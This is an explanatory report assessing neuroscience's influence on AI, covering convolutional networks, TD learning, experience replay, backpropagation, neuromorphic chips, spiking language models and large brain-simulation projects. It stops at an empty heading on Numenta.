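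Weight sharing, the most useful detail of Fukushima's network, contradicts what Hubel and Wiesel recorded, as Gershman points out. Weight sharing assumes that the cells of a layer are shifted copies of one another, but in the 1959 study the regions that cells responded to varied in shape and ranged in size from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. The cells also differed in other ways that convolutional networks leave out. Hubel and Wiesel tested 45 cells for their response to each eye and found that 36 responded to only one eye and nine to either. In 1974 they reported that the regions grow larger away from the centre of gaze.

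Weight sharing works because the same object can appear anywhere in a picture, which an engineer could notice without studying the brain. Fukushima may well have got the idea by simplifying a real pattern in the visual cortex, where each part has cells for edges at many different angles. But a brain can't share weights in this way, because each synapse is physically separate.

Engineers had other routes to convolutional networks. Convolution, which slides one small filter across a signal, was already standard in image processing. In the late 1980s Alexander Waibel and colleagues shared weights across time in a speech recogniser, because a sound can begin at any moment. Someone would probably have combined these ideas for images before long, so Hubel and Wiesel's work likely sped up the invention of convolutional networks rather than making it possible.

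Zador and colleagues suggest that decades passed between the discovery and its use because few neuroscientists were trained or funded to help AI. That could account for some of the 21 years before the neocognitron, but it is a poor explanation of the wait from 1989 until 2012, when convolutional networks became dominant in computer vision. By 1989 researchers had the design and the training method. They still lacked large collections of labelled images and fast graphics processors, which neuroscience could not have supplied.

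### Temporal-difference learning

A reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a basic method of reinforcement learning, deals with this by correcting each prediction as soon as a better one is available. Let V(s) be the reward that the learner expects from situation s onwards. When it moves to the next situation, s′, and receives a reward r, it makes this change:

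V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size is α, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error.

Suppose a dog has learned that a light means food, so V(light) is 1. An experimenter now plays a tone before the light and gives no food. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9. When the light follows the tone, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. V(tone) therefore rises from 0 to 0.09, although food has never followed the tone.

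Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and Ivan Pavlov observed it in dogs long before anyone wrote down the rule. The leading mathematical model of conditioning in the 1970s, by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, couldn't explain it, because that model compares predictions only with the reward itself. Hassabis and colleagues cite second-order conditioning as evidence that TD learning grew out of research on animals.

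Gershman tests this claim by comparing two works on conditioning by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, a 1981 paper and a 1990 book chapter. Both draw on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter uses TD learning. Between the two works, Sutton and Barto worked out what problem a reward learner has to solve, and Sutton published the general TD algorithm in 1988. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto would have found the algorithm by 1981.

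This shows that the data weren't enough to produce the algorithm, but they may still have made a large difference. Sutton and Barto devised the 1981 model to explain how animals learn. It already changed its connections according to how its output rose or fell from one moment to the next, which is a large part of the idea behind TD learning. The mathematical aim of predicting total future reward came later, from work on the engineering problem.

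In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a draughts program that used a version of temporal-difference (TD) learning. The program adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of positions a few moves later. Samuel didn't refer to animal learning, so TD learning would probably have existed without psychology, though the general theory might have come later.

Research on neurons had little to do with the origin of reinforcement learning. Zador and colleagues write that insights into neural activity, as well as behaviour, directly inspired it, but the most relevant recordings came afterwards. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal meant juice, they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed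 to come, their activity dropped when it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the prediction error in temporal-difference (TD) learning follows the same pattern. It is positive at the signal, zero when the expected juice arrives, and negative when the juice doesn't arrive.

In this case, an algorithm helped neuroscientists understand the brain. Hassabis and colleagues accept much of this in a blog post about their review, where they say that the original idea came from psychology and that machine learning researchers developed it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether psychology counts as neuroscience.

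### Experience replay

The Atari program, called the deep Q-network or DQN, learned to play 49 video games from the screen and the score alone. On 29 of them, it earned more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. DQN stored its million most recent frames of play and learned from batches of 32 moments drawn at random from this store, a technique called experience replay.

Random replay, in which the program learns from past moments of a game drawn at random, solves two problems. Successive moments are nearly alike, so learning from them in order is inefficient and pushes the weights in one direction. The program's current habits also determine what it sees next. If it tends to move left, it learns mostly about the left of the screen, which can strengthen the habit or make learning unstable.

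Mnih and colleagues called experience replay "biologically inspired" in 2015, and Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* called it "neurobiologically inspired". Hassabis and colleagues go further, writing that it was "directly inspired" by theories of memory. The theory they have in mind is that the hippocampus records new experiences quickly and replays them during rest and sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them gradually without losing existing knowledge.

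The dates don't fit this account well, because experience replay came before most of the evidence for replay in the brain, though not before the general idea. Long-Ji Lin, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described the method in the early 1990s, and his 1993 thesis is the usual reference. He wanted robots to learn more from each trial so that they would need fewer of them. The main evidence that groups of hippocampal cells repeat their earlier activity during sleep appeared in 1994, and a 1996 study found signs that they also repeat its order. The general idea dates back at least to 1971, when David Marr proposed that the hippocampus stores memories temporarily and later passes them to the cortex. In 1989, Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson found that hippocampal cells that had been active while a rat was awake fired more when it later slept.

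AI research also influenced the theory. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published it in 1995, partly to explain why brains avoid a fault of artificial neural networks, which tend to lose an old skill when they learn a new one.

DeepMind's explanation of replay changed between two papers. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described the first version of DQN, which played seven games. It credited replay only to Lin and justified it on engineering grounds, without mentioning the brain. The 2015 paper added references to the hippocampus, and its authors now included Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who both had a background in neuroscience. Its technical section still credited replay to Lin alone. DeepMind's neuroscientists may still have noticed an old technique because it reminded them of the hippocampus, even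 though the 2013 paper didn't mention this. If so, neuroscience helped them choose a method that already existed.

DQN replays single moments in random order because training on them in their original order causes trouble. This useful feature isn't a copy of the brain either. When a rat rests after running through a maze, its hippocampus tends to replay stretches of the journey in order and much faster than they happened. Hippocampal replay also seems to favour rewarding events, while DQN gives every stored moment the same chance of being replayed. Engineers later improved DQN by replaying some moments more often, but they chose the moments with the largest prediction errors, following an idea that other engineers had published in 1993.

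Replay itself made a large difference. Mnih and colleagues trained versions of DQN with and without it for 10 million frames. They did the same for a second technique, a "target network", which is a copy of the network that stays fixed for a while and so gives the program a steadier target to learn from. Duke University (2025) reproduces the scores in lecture slides:

| Game | Neither technique | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
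|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |

In Breakout, replay alone raised the score about 80-fold, while the target network alone raised it about threefold. But in a fourth game, Seaquest, the target network alone scored higher, with 1,003 compared to about 820 for replay alone. These results show that replay matters to DQN, but they can't show that DQN used it because of research on the hippocampus.

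### Backpropagation as the contrary case

Backpropagation is at least as important to modern AI as any of these methods, and it did not come from any finding about neurons. Control engineers used similar calculations in the early 1960s to plan flight paths. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, published the general form of the method as a way to track rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos proposed using it for learning in 1974, and later said that Sigmund Freud's psychoanalytic theory of psychic energy had given him the idea of a backward flow. Since several people reached the method from different starting points, researchers would almost certainly have found it without any research on the brain.

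Hassabis and colleagues credit a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in the 1980s, including David Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton, with being the first to see what backpropagation could do for AI. Most AI researchers at the time were writing programs that manipulated symbols by rules. The group persisted with neural networks because it believed that thought arises from many simple units working together. Brain research gave them a reason to work on the right kind of machine, but not the method for training it.

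If AI researchers had insisted on biological realism, they might have rejected backpropagation. It needs a backward signal that depends on the exact strength of the forward connections. It also keeps learning separate from normal use, which a brain is unlikely to do, as *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) explains. The Boltzmann machine, which Hinton and two colleagues published in 1985, was more realistic because it changes each connection using only the activity at its two ends. It was elegant but very slow to train, and backpropagation soon overtook it.

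Later work suggests that the brain could be doing something related to backpropagation. In a method called feedback alignment, the error travels back through a separate set of connections with fixed random strengths. The forward weights gradually adapt until even this random feedback becomes useful. Another method copies only the sign of each forward weight, positive or negative, and in some cases performs nearly as well as backpropagation on ImageNet. Etter reviews these and several other substitutes, but still regards backpropagation as the best way to train artificial networks. The brain may therefore be able to approximate backpropagation, but engineers have so far had little reason to use such an approximation.

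### Dropout and some smaller claims

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, often half of them, for each training example. The Transmitter describes it as imitating the occasional misfiring of neurons, and Hassabis and colleagues also trace it to the randomness of neurons. Hinton and colleagues gave other reasons in the 2012 paper that introduced it, namely that it stops units from relying on particular partners and that its effect resembles averaging the answers of many different networks. Their biological comparison was with sexual reproduction, which breaks up combinations of genes that work only together. They may also have had neural noise in mind, but the method doesn't depend on it.

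John Hopfield's 1982 network can recall a whole memory from part of it. Hassabis and colleagues count this kind of recall as a concept that AI took from neuroscience. Gershman lists networks of this type among the ideas that neuroscience took from statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. Both accounts can be fair, because Hopfield was a physicist who applied the mathematics of magnets to a question about memory.

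A stronger case is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017. Neuroscientists had found that when mice learn a task, some synapses grow and stay larger for months, even as the mice learn other things. When the neuroscientists reversed the growth, the mice lost the skill. The DeepMind method likewise protects old skills by making the weights that matter most to them harder to change. The finding came first, the inventors used it, and the borrowed principle is part of why the method works, although statistics supplied the formula for deciding which weights matter. But the method has had far less influence than convolutional networks. AI researchers have therefore borrowed from neuroscience recently, and the remaining question is how often this leads to methods that most of the field adopts.

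### What citations can and can't show

Researchers can use citation counts to study the whole field instead of a few famous cases. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a database of academic papers going back to 1950. Early AI researchers often cited work in fields as distant as philosophy and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Frank and colleagues also report that AI has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

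AI researchers do still cite research on the mind. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,006 LLM papers from leading AI venues between 2023 and 2025, and found that they cited 2,544 psychology publications. But both results concern psychology more than neuroscience, and an LLM paper may cite psychology only because it gives a model a personality questionnaire.

Citations also don't reliably show what caused an advance. DeepMind's 2013 paper on DQN cited no research on the hippocampus, but its 2015 paper did, although both programs used the same kind of replay. Hassabis and colleagues believe that some borrowing goes unacknowledged, which a count of references would miss. The trend fits Gershman's view better than theirs, but it is weak evidence for either.

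### How defenders can answer Gershman

Hassabis and colleagues say they want to borrow the brain's algorithms and general organisation, not the details of its circuits, and they treat biological realism as a guide. Gershman agrees that nobody could transfer all the details, but he objects that researchers can't choose which ones to keep without already having a theory of what the brain is computing. Such theories have mostly come from outside biology. For example, neuroscientists took information theory from engineers to explain how the senses encode signals.

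TD learning supports Gershman here, since Sutton and Barto understood the conditioning data better once they had the algorithm. Convolutional networks are a partial counterexample. To explain their own recordings, the biologists Hubel and Wiesel proposed a theory about computation, in which complex cells are built out of simple ones. Fukushima added weight sharing, but he took the alternating layers from their theory.

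Zador returned to the subject in The Transmitter later in 2024 and emphasised that adjustable connections remain central to AI. That is a good answer to the claim that neuroscience contributed nothing, but Gershman doesn't make that claim. Zador's essay also presents convolutional networks and reinforcement learning as successes without addressing Gershman's points about shared weights or the slow arrival of TD learning.

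Etter acknowledges a long history of failed attempts to use neuroscience in AI, and suggests that the failures often reflect gaps in our understanding of the brain. This may be true in particular cases, but it is too convenient as a general defence, because it lets people credit the brain for every success and explain away every failure by saying we don't know the brain well enough. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which findings are understood well enough to be useful.

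Zador and colleagues also concede that the ideas AI has borrowed from neuroscience often rest on decades-old findings. They see a missed opportunity, because neuroscientists have learned an enormous amount since then. But the reliance on old findings could just as well mean that the broad ideas were the valuable ones and AI has already used them. AI progressed fastest after the two fields became less connected, so the lack of new borrowing hasn't obviously slowed it.

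Neither side's examples provide much evidence about innate drives. The ideas that AI successfully borrowed from brain research concern how to connect units, where to store what a system learns, and how to learn from a reward once someone has defined it. None of them involved copying the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that, on Byrnes's account, determine what an animal finds rewarding.

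## Neuromorphic chips and what became of them

AI researchers dropped all-or-none firing from the artificial neuron because it made networks hard to train, but neuromorphic engineers kept it in their chips, hoping to match the brain's low energy use. The field dates from the 1980s and has produced machines with up to a billion artificial neurons, but almost all AI still runs on conventional processors.

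### How a spiking neuron works

A resting neuron has a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane. In *Spike-based neuromorphic computing*, Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues put the typical firing threshold at −55 millivolts. If incoming signals don't push the voltage that high, it drifts back to its resting level.

The leaky integrate-and-fire model keeps only the build-up, the leak and the firing. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give a version in which time advances in steps. If the potential returns to zero after each spike, the rule is

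vₜ₊₁ = λ(1 − sₜ)vₜ + xₜ₊₁

Here v is the neuron's potential and x is the total weighted input at each step. The leak is λ, the fraction of the potential that survives from one step to the next. The neuron's output s is 1 if v has reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.8 and a threshold of 1, a short run looks like this:

| Step | Input | Potential | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
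| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.9 | no |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.22 | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | no |

Three inputs of 0.5 in a row make the neuron fire. With two empty steps between inputs, the potential would reach only 0.89 and the neuron wouldn't fire. A steady input of 0.15 would never make it fire, because the leak would keep the potential below 0.75. A spiking neuron is therefore sensitive to the timing of its inputs in a way that an ordinary artificial neuron isn't.

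### Why spikes can save energy

A neuromorphic processor can sleep until a spike arrives, because a neuron that receives no spikes has nothing to respond to. Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic machines at the University of Manchester, explained this main principle in an interview for *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026).

Spikes also simplify the arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 inputs each connect to 1,000 neurons. An ordinary network multiplies every input by every weight, which takes a million multiplications. A spike always has the value 1, so the receiving neuron just adds the weight. If 20 of the inputs spike in one time step, the chip does 20,000 additions. But a spiking network usually runs for several steps before it gives an answer, and after 50 such steps it has done a million additions. By then most of the saving is gone, although an addition uses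 less energy than a multiplication.

Spikes therefore help most when little is happening, as in a device that listens all day for one spoken command, and least in a data centre, where processors handle requests almost constantly.

Neuromorphic chips also save energy by keeping memory next to the arithmetic, as the brain does, so that they move less data. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that an 8-bit multiplication used about 0.2 picojoules on the chips he considered, while fetching a number from a separate memory chip used hundreds of picojoules. Engineers can put memory next to the arithmetic without using spikes.

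### Training a network that spikes

Keeping all-or-none firing also keeps its zero slope. In the run above, the neuron's potential was 0.9 at the second step, but the zero slope gives the training program no signal that the neuron nearly fired.

Surrogate gradients get round this with a deliberate inconsistency. When the network runs forwards, its neurons spike as usual. When the training program works backwards to adjust the weights, it pretends that each neuron's output rises smoothly near the threshold. One common choice for the pretended slope is

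1 / (1 + k|v − θ|)²

where θ is the threshold and k controls how quickly the slope falls away. With θ = 1 and k = 10, a neuron at 0.9 has a slope of 0.25, and a neuron at 0.5 has one of about 0.03. Training therefore mostly changes the neurons that were close to firing. The pretended slope isn't the true slope of the loss, so nothing guarantees that a step will improve the network, but in practice it usually does.

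Training with surrogate gradients takes a lot of memory, because the program has to record every neuron's potential at every time step. A network that runs for 100 steps needs roughly 100 times as much memory for this as one that computes its answer in a single pass. Surrogate gradients make spiking networks usable, but they do so through backpropagation, which comes from conventional AI rather than from the brain. Engineers normally run this training on ordinary graphics processors, then load the finished weights onto a neuromorphic chip.

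### From Mead's circuits to NorthPole

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, coined the word "neuromorphic" and built analogue circuits in the 1980s that behaved like neurons and synapses. He had noticed that at low voltages, the current through a transistor depends on voltage in much the same way as the current through the channels in a neuron's membrane. A few transistors could therefore reproduce behaviour that a digital computer would have to calculate. With his student Misha Mahowald he built a silicon retina, which eventually led to event cameras, in which each pixel sends a signal only when the light falling on it changes, so a still scene produces almost no data. These cameras are probably the field's clearest practical success, although they are sensors rather than AI systems.

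IBM tried to turn the idea into a general processor. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave the company about $53 million from 2008, and in 2014 IBM presented TrueNorth, a digital chip with a million spiking neurons and 256 million synapses. It used about 70 milliwatts, a tiny fraction of what a desktop processor uses. TrueNorth couldn't learn, so researchers had to train networks elsewhere and then fit them to its unusual circuits. Brian Van Essen, whose group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did this, said in IEEE Spectrum's 2017 article *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* that doing so remained a challenge. By then IBM counted more than 130 users at over 40 universities and research centres.

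TrueNorth's successor, NorthPole, has no spiking neurons. Dharmendra Modha, who led both projects, and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2023. It has 256 cores, each with its own memory beside its arithmetic circuits, and it runs ordinary deep networks using low-precision numbers. On a standard image-recognition network, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processor) made with a comparable manufacturing process. IBM had kept the brain-like placement of memory close to computation but dropped spiking, and the resulting chip was much more useful for mainstream AI.

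A drawback of this arrangement is that NorthPole has only 224 megabytes of on-chip memory, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. At half a byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would take up 35 gigabytes and need more than 150 chips. IBM has run language models this way, but the ones it reported in 2024 had only a few billion weights.

### SpiNNaker and Loihi

Steve Furber, one of the designers of the original Arm processor, developed the SpiNNaker machine at Manchester to model brains in real time, according to Arm. It simulates neurons in software on small Arm processors, so neuroscientists can change the neuron model without changing the chip. The full machine cost about £15 million and has run with over a million processor cores since 2018. Rhodes and colleagues used part of it to simulate about 77,000 neurons, roughly the number beneath one square millimetre of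 cortical surface, at the speed of a real brain.

Christian Mayr's group in Dresden led development of the next chip, SpiNNaker2, as part of the Human Brain Project, according to EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Neuromorphic computing for nuclear deterrence solutions* describes hardware support for both spiking and ordinary deep networks, so the designers were not relying on spiking networks alone. Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, installed a SpiNNaker2 machine in 2025 that can simulate 150 to 180 million neurons, according to insideHPC's *SpiNNcloud Deploys Brain-Inspired Supercomputer at Sandia* (2025).

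Intel's 2017 Loihi chip has 128 cores with 1,024 spiking neurons each, and it can change its synapses while it runs. In 2020 Intel combined 768 of these chips into Pohoiki Springs, a system with 100 million neurons that drew under 500 watts. Loihi 2 followed in 2021 with up to a million neurons per chip. Its spikes can carry graded values as well as binary ones, as *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) describes. Mike Davies, who runs Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, told Ward-Foxton (2023), in *What Is Holding Back Neuromorphic Computing?*, that Loihi 2 had begun to blur the boundary between neuromorphic chips and ordinary AI accelerators, and that the best design isn't necessarily the closest to biology.

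In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, the largest neuromorphic system at the time. It has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven, with 1.15 billion neurons and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. Intel reported that it could do 15 trillion operations per second per watt on conventional deep networks, which it said compared favourably with GPUs. But according to the small print, the test network processed random noise, engineers had removed nine-tenths of its connections, and only 10% of its neurons were active at a time. These conditions strongly favour a chip that saves energy by skipping work. The test measured how fast Hala Point can calculate, not how well it does any task.

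### Two predictions from 2017

At a 2017 conference, IEEE Spectrum asked Furber when neuromorphic engineers would be able to produce low-power parts for mobile phones, and he said five years, with 80% confidence. That September Apple introduced a phone with a dedicated circuit for neural networks, and other manufacturers did the same, but these circuits were conventional. By 2022 neuromorphic processors had no significant place in phones. Furber could claim partial success, because the question was about what engineers could produce, and companies did make spiking chips that used little enough power for a phone. In 2023 the event-camera company Prophesee also announced a partnership with Qualcomm to bring its sensors to phones. But his answer failed as a forecast of the market. Some optimists at the same conference hoped that commercial products for server farms might arrive within two years,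 and that did not happen either.

One miss at 80% confidence doesn't show poor judgement, because a well-calibrated forecaster should miss one such forecast in five. Furber also acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that nobody had a compelling high-volume application in which neuromorphic chips beat the alternative.

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in the same article that the energy advantage of neuromorphic chips disappeared once one took accuracy into account. He had an obvious commercial interest, but he was largely right about image recognition. In 2016, IBM researchers had reported TrueNorth's accuracy on CIFAR-10, an image recognition test with ten kinds of object. It was about 83% with one chip and 89% with several, when the best conventional networks were above 95%.

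Dally's claim doesn't hold for every task. In 2018 Peter Blouw, Chris Eliasmith and colleagues compared Loihi with other processors at recognising a spoken command, using networks of equal accuracy. Loihi used about a hundredth of the energy of a GPU, and about a fifth of the energy of a small conventional chip that Intel sold for this sort of work. The second comparison is fairer, because GPUs are designed to process large batches and the test gave them one recording at a time.

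Similarly, a 2021 survey by Davies and colleagues found that ordinary deep networks that pass signals in one direction gained little or nothing from running on Loihi. Networks with feedback, precise timing and sparse activity sometimes needed orders of magnitude less time and energy. Dally was therefore right about the networks most AI companies wanted to run, but wrong if he meant that the hardware had no advantage for any network.

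### The field in late 2026

Loihi 2 is now five years old, and it is still the newest chip listed on Intel's programme page, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*. The programme survived the company's cuts, according to *Intel, behind in AI chips, bets on quantum and neuromorphic processors* (2026). In May, Intel made its new chief technology officer, Pushkar Ranade, responsible for neuromorphic computing, among other areas (Intel, 2026). Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture modelled on the brain, "possibly neuromorphic". Intel still seems interested, but it evidently doesn't expect to replace the GPU soon.

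Researchers still find uses for Loihi 2. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compared it with a small Nvidia computer at simulating a worm's nervous system. The largest simulation ran 1,211 times faster on Loihi 2 and used less than a two-thousandth of the energy. Most of the energy saving came from the shorter running time, since the Nvidia machine drew less than twice as much power. The Nvidia machine ran NEURON, a standard program for detailed biological simulation, so the result is better evidence about modelling worms than about AI.

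Robot control is closer to becoming a product. In *The More the Merrier* (2026), researchers ran a robot's control network on two or three Loihi 2 chips. Each decision took 88 milliseconds and 78 millijoules. In theory, the network's 30,000 neurons should have fitted on four cores, but the network had so many connections that it needed 250 to 300. This illustrates how the neuron counts in press releases exaggerate what these machines can hold.

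Much smaller chips process sensor data. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) lists SynSense's Xylo 2, which has 1,000 neurons and uses about 0.6 milliwatts, compared with about a watt for a single Loihi 2. Wei (2026), in *WRC2026*, likewise describes brain-inspired computing as entering robots through sensing and low-level control rather than planning.

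The company behind SpiNNaker2 has moved furthest towards mainstream AI. It began in 2021 as SpiNNcloud, a spin-off from Dresden's technical university, and renamed itself Sparxity in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* that the company has raised $90 million in total, made more than 70,000 chips and installed 12 racks of its systems. Peddie (2026) reports in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* that one of them, with 656,640 cores, is at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany.

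Sparxity now focuses on "dynamic sparsity", which means skipping the parts of a network that a given input doesn't need. It aims to run very sparse models up to 44 times faster, and on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it describes its next chip as hardware for generative AI. The clearest example of a dynamically sparse model is a mixture of experts, a method that engineers revived in 2017 for reasons unrelated to the brain. The company has kept the idea of skipping unnecessary computation, but it now expects the need for it to come from conventional AI.

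### Language models that spike

Researchers can train a spiking language model from scratch with surrogate gradients. Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues did so in 2023 with SpikeGPT, but their largest version had 216 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as the largest conventional models of the time. Pan, Feng and colleagues instead built SpikingBrain by converting Qwen2.5-7B, an open non-spiking model from Alibaba, using about 2% of the text needed to train a comparable model from scratch.

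Pan and colleagues removed most of what makes a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron brain-like. They found that the leak and the reset made training complicated and unstable, and that a fixed threshold left many neurons either silent or overactive, so they dropped the leak and made the threshold adjust to the neuron's potential. During training, each neuron outputs a whole number. A chip can later convert that number into a train of spikes, for example by writing 5 in binary as spike, no spike, spike. On average, 69% of the positions in these trains had no spike, so a suitable chip could skip them.

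*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) converted a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The converted model kept over 95% of Qwen3-4B's average score on a broad set of general tests and consistently beat the older Qwen2.5-3B. Expressing its activity as spikes lowered performance by only 0.69%. The conversion worked well, but the model's ability came from Qwen's ordinary training, and Qwen3-4B was itself far behind the leading models of 2026.

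The best-known figure for SpikingBrain2.0 is that it starts to answer ten times sooner than the original when the input is four million word fragments long. That speed-up was measured on GPUs and came from a form of attention that needs less computation, not from spikes. In a simulation of the hardware, spikes cut power by 46.5% at the higher of two clock speeds, compared with the same chip design using ordinary 8-bit numbers. Halving the power would be worthwhile, but it is far smaller than the thousandfold differences that make people look to the brain. A measurement on a real chip suggests a similar gain. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a small language model on Loihi 2 and reported up to three times the speed and half the energy of a transformer on a GPU for portable devices.

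### Why the effect on AI has been small

One explanation is that engineers copied the wrong level of the brain. IEEE Spectrum noted that nobody knew whether spikes are central to how the mind works or a by-product of biology. There is a good case that they are a by-product. A nerve fibre conducts poorly and, as Gebregiorgis and colleagues describe, has to regenerate the signal at intervals along its length. Repeated regeneration preserves an all-or-none pulse but would degrade a finely graded voltage. A wire on a chip can easily carry an 8-bit number. The chips' history also supports this explanation, since IBM, Intel, Sparxity and the SpikingBrain team all moved away from plain spikes as they moved towards mainstream AI.

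Another explanation is that conventional chips already had the tools and the market. Deep learning consists largely of matrix multiplication, which simple circuits do well, and GPUs were on sale to gamers before AI researchers needed them. By 2017 almost every university computing department had people who could program GPUs, while the leading neuromorphic conference attracted a few hundred people. This explanation is incomplete, because Google introduced its own AI chip in the same period and soon relied on it heavily. But Google's chip, unlike TrueNorth, ran the networks that its engineers already had. NorthPole is a better test because it runs ordinary networks and uses much less energy than GPUs, yet it hasn't displaced them. This suggests that the market would have been a serious obstacle even if engineers had copied the right level from the start.

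Many people in the field prefer a third explanation, that the hardware is sound but nobody has found the algorithms to suit it. The 2021 survey of Loihi gives this some support, since the gains were largest for the least conventional networks. Spiking networks also run slowly on GPUs, so few researchers experiment with them and nobody discovers what they are good for, which gives others little reason to try them. But people could say of any unsuccessful machine that nobody has found the right algorithms yet. The explanation would be convincing if someone found a spiking algorithm that beat ordinary networks on a task many people care about. So far, over 35 years of work have produced such results mainly for small problems.

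Neuromorphic researchers can fairly reply that AI was not always the goal. Furber built SpiNNaker to study the brain, and told IEEE Spectrum he was far more certain of its value for that than of his forecast about phones. Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, argued in the same article for building chips that compute as neurons do and then seeing what they make possible. Rhodes is more cautious. He grants that scientists know too little about the brain to use it as a complete blueprint, but thinks engineers can already use the principles they understand, such as event-driven processing and distributed memory.

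The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* cites a January 2025 paper in *Nature* that argued the technology was ready for production. The Next Platform article also describes a field still looking for its "killer app", which is close to what Furber said eight years earlier. Intel's candidate is a language model that keeps learning in use and so doesn't need periodic retraining. Loihi's adjustable synapses make that a natural thing to try, but Intel presented it in 2024 as a hope for future systems, and the efficiency test on Hala Point involved no learning.

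## Brain simulations and software modelled on the cortex

Software modelled on the brain can be run on the same computers and tested on the same tasks as other AI programs, so its failure should be easier to interpret than that of a neuromorphic processor. In practice, several of the best-known projects were never tested this way. Researchers test a theory of the cortex fairly if they turn it into a program, give the program a task that other methods also attempt, and supply enough data and computing power. Ideally, they also replace the brain-derived part with an ordinary one and measure the difference.

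### Simulating the brain cell by cell

In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at EPFL in Lausanne. His team measured the shapes, electrical properties and connections of neurons and built them into a computer model. Markram hoped that a detailed enough copy would behave like a brain. In July 2009 he told an audience that he could simulate a human brain within ten years, and that a hologram would then come and talk to them (Orbiter, 2019).

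The European Commission launched the much larger Human Brain Project in 2013, with Markram as a director. Its goal was to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*. In July 2014 more than 250 neuroscientists threatened to boycott the project. They objected to how Markram and his colleagues ran it and to a plan that pushed out research on cognition. Peter Dayan of University College London called the aim of a larger simulation "radically premature", according to press reports quoted by Mind Matters (2020). A Commission review panel made some of the same criticisms in 2015. The project then changed its management and turned towards tools for neuroscientists, as the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) describes.

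That year Markram's team published a model of about 30,000 neurons from a rodent's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. The model reproduced some patterns of activity seen in real tissue, but it left out plasticity, so it couldn't learn, and nobody gave it a task. These omissions limited it more than its size did. In Futurism's *Oversold Science*, the neuroscientist Anne Churchland doubts that simulating 70 billion neurons would give her anything she couldn't get from simulating a few hundred thousand.

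Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the Human Brain Project received €607 million of a promised €1 billion, including €406 million from the EU. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain, and Blue Brain closed the following year. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) nevertheless praises its digital brain atlases, simulation platforms and neuromorphic computing. The project's own *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts over 3,000 publications from 155 institutions. The project had changed its aims by then, so the favourable assessment is compatible with the missed goal.

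Neither project had a theory of learning to test, so neither provides much evidence about whether the cortex's algorithm would make good AI. They do show that a simulation can include a great deal of biological detail and still yield nothing an AI researcher can use. In *Crossing the Cleft*, Chance, Aimone and colleagues (2020) suggest this is because neuroscientists mostly publish descriptions of the brain's parts rather than accounts of what the parts do, an explanation that fits Gershman's argument.

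### Numenta

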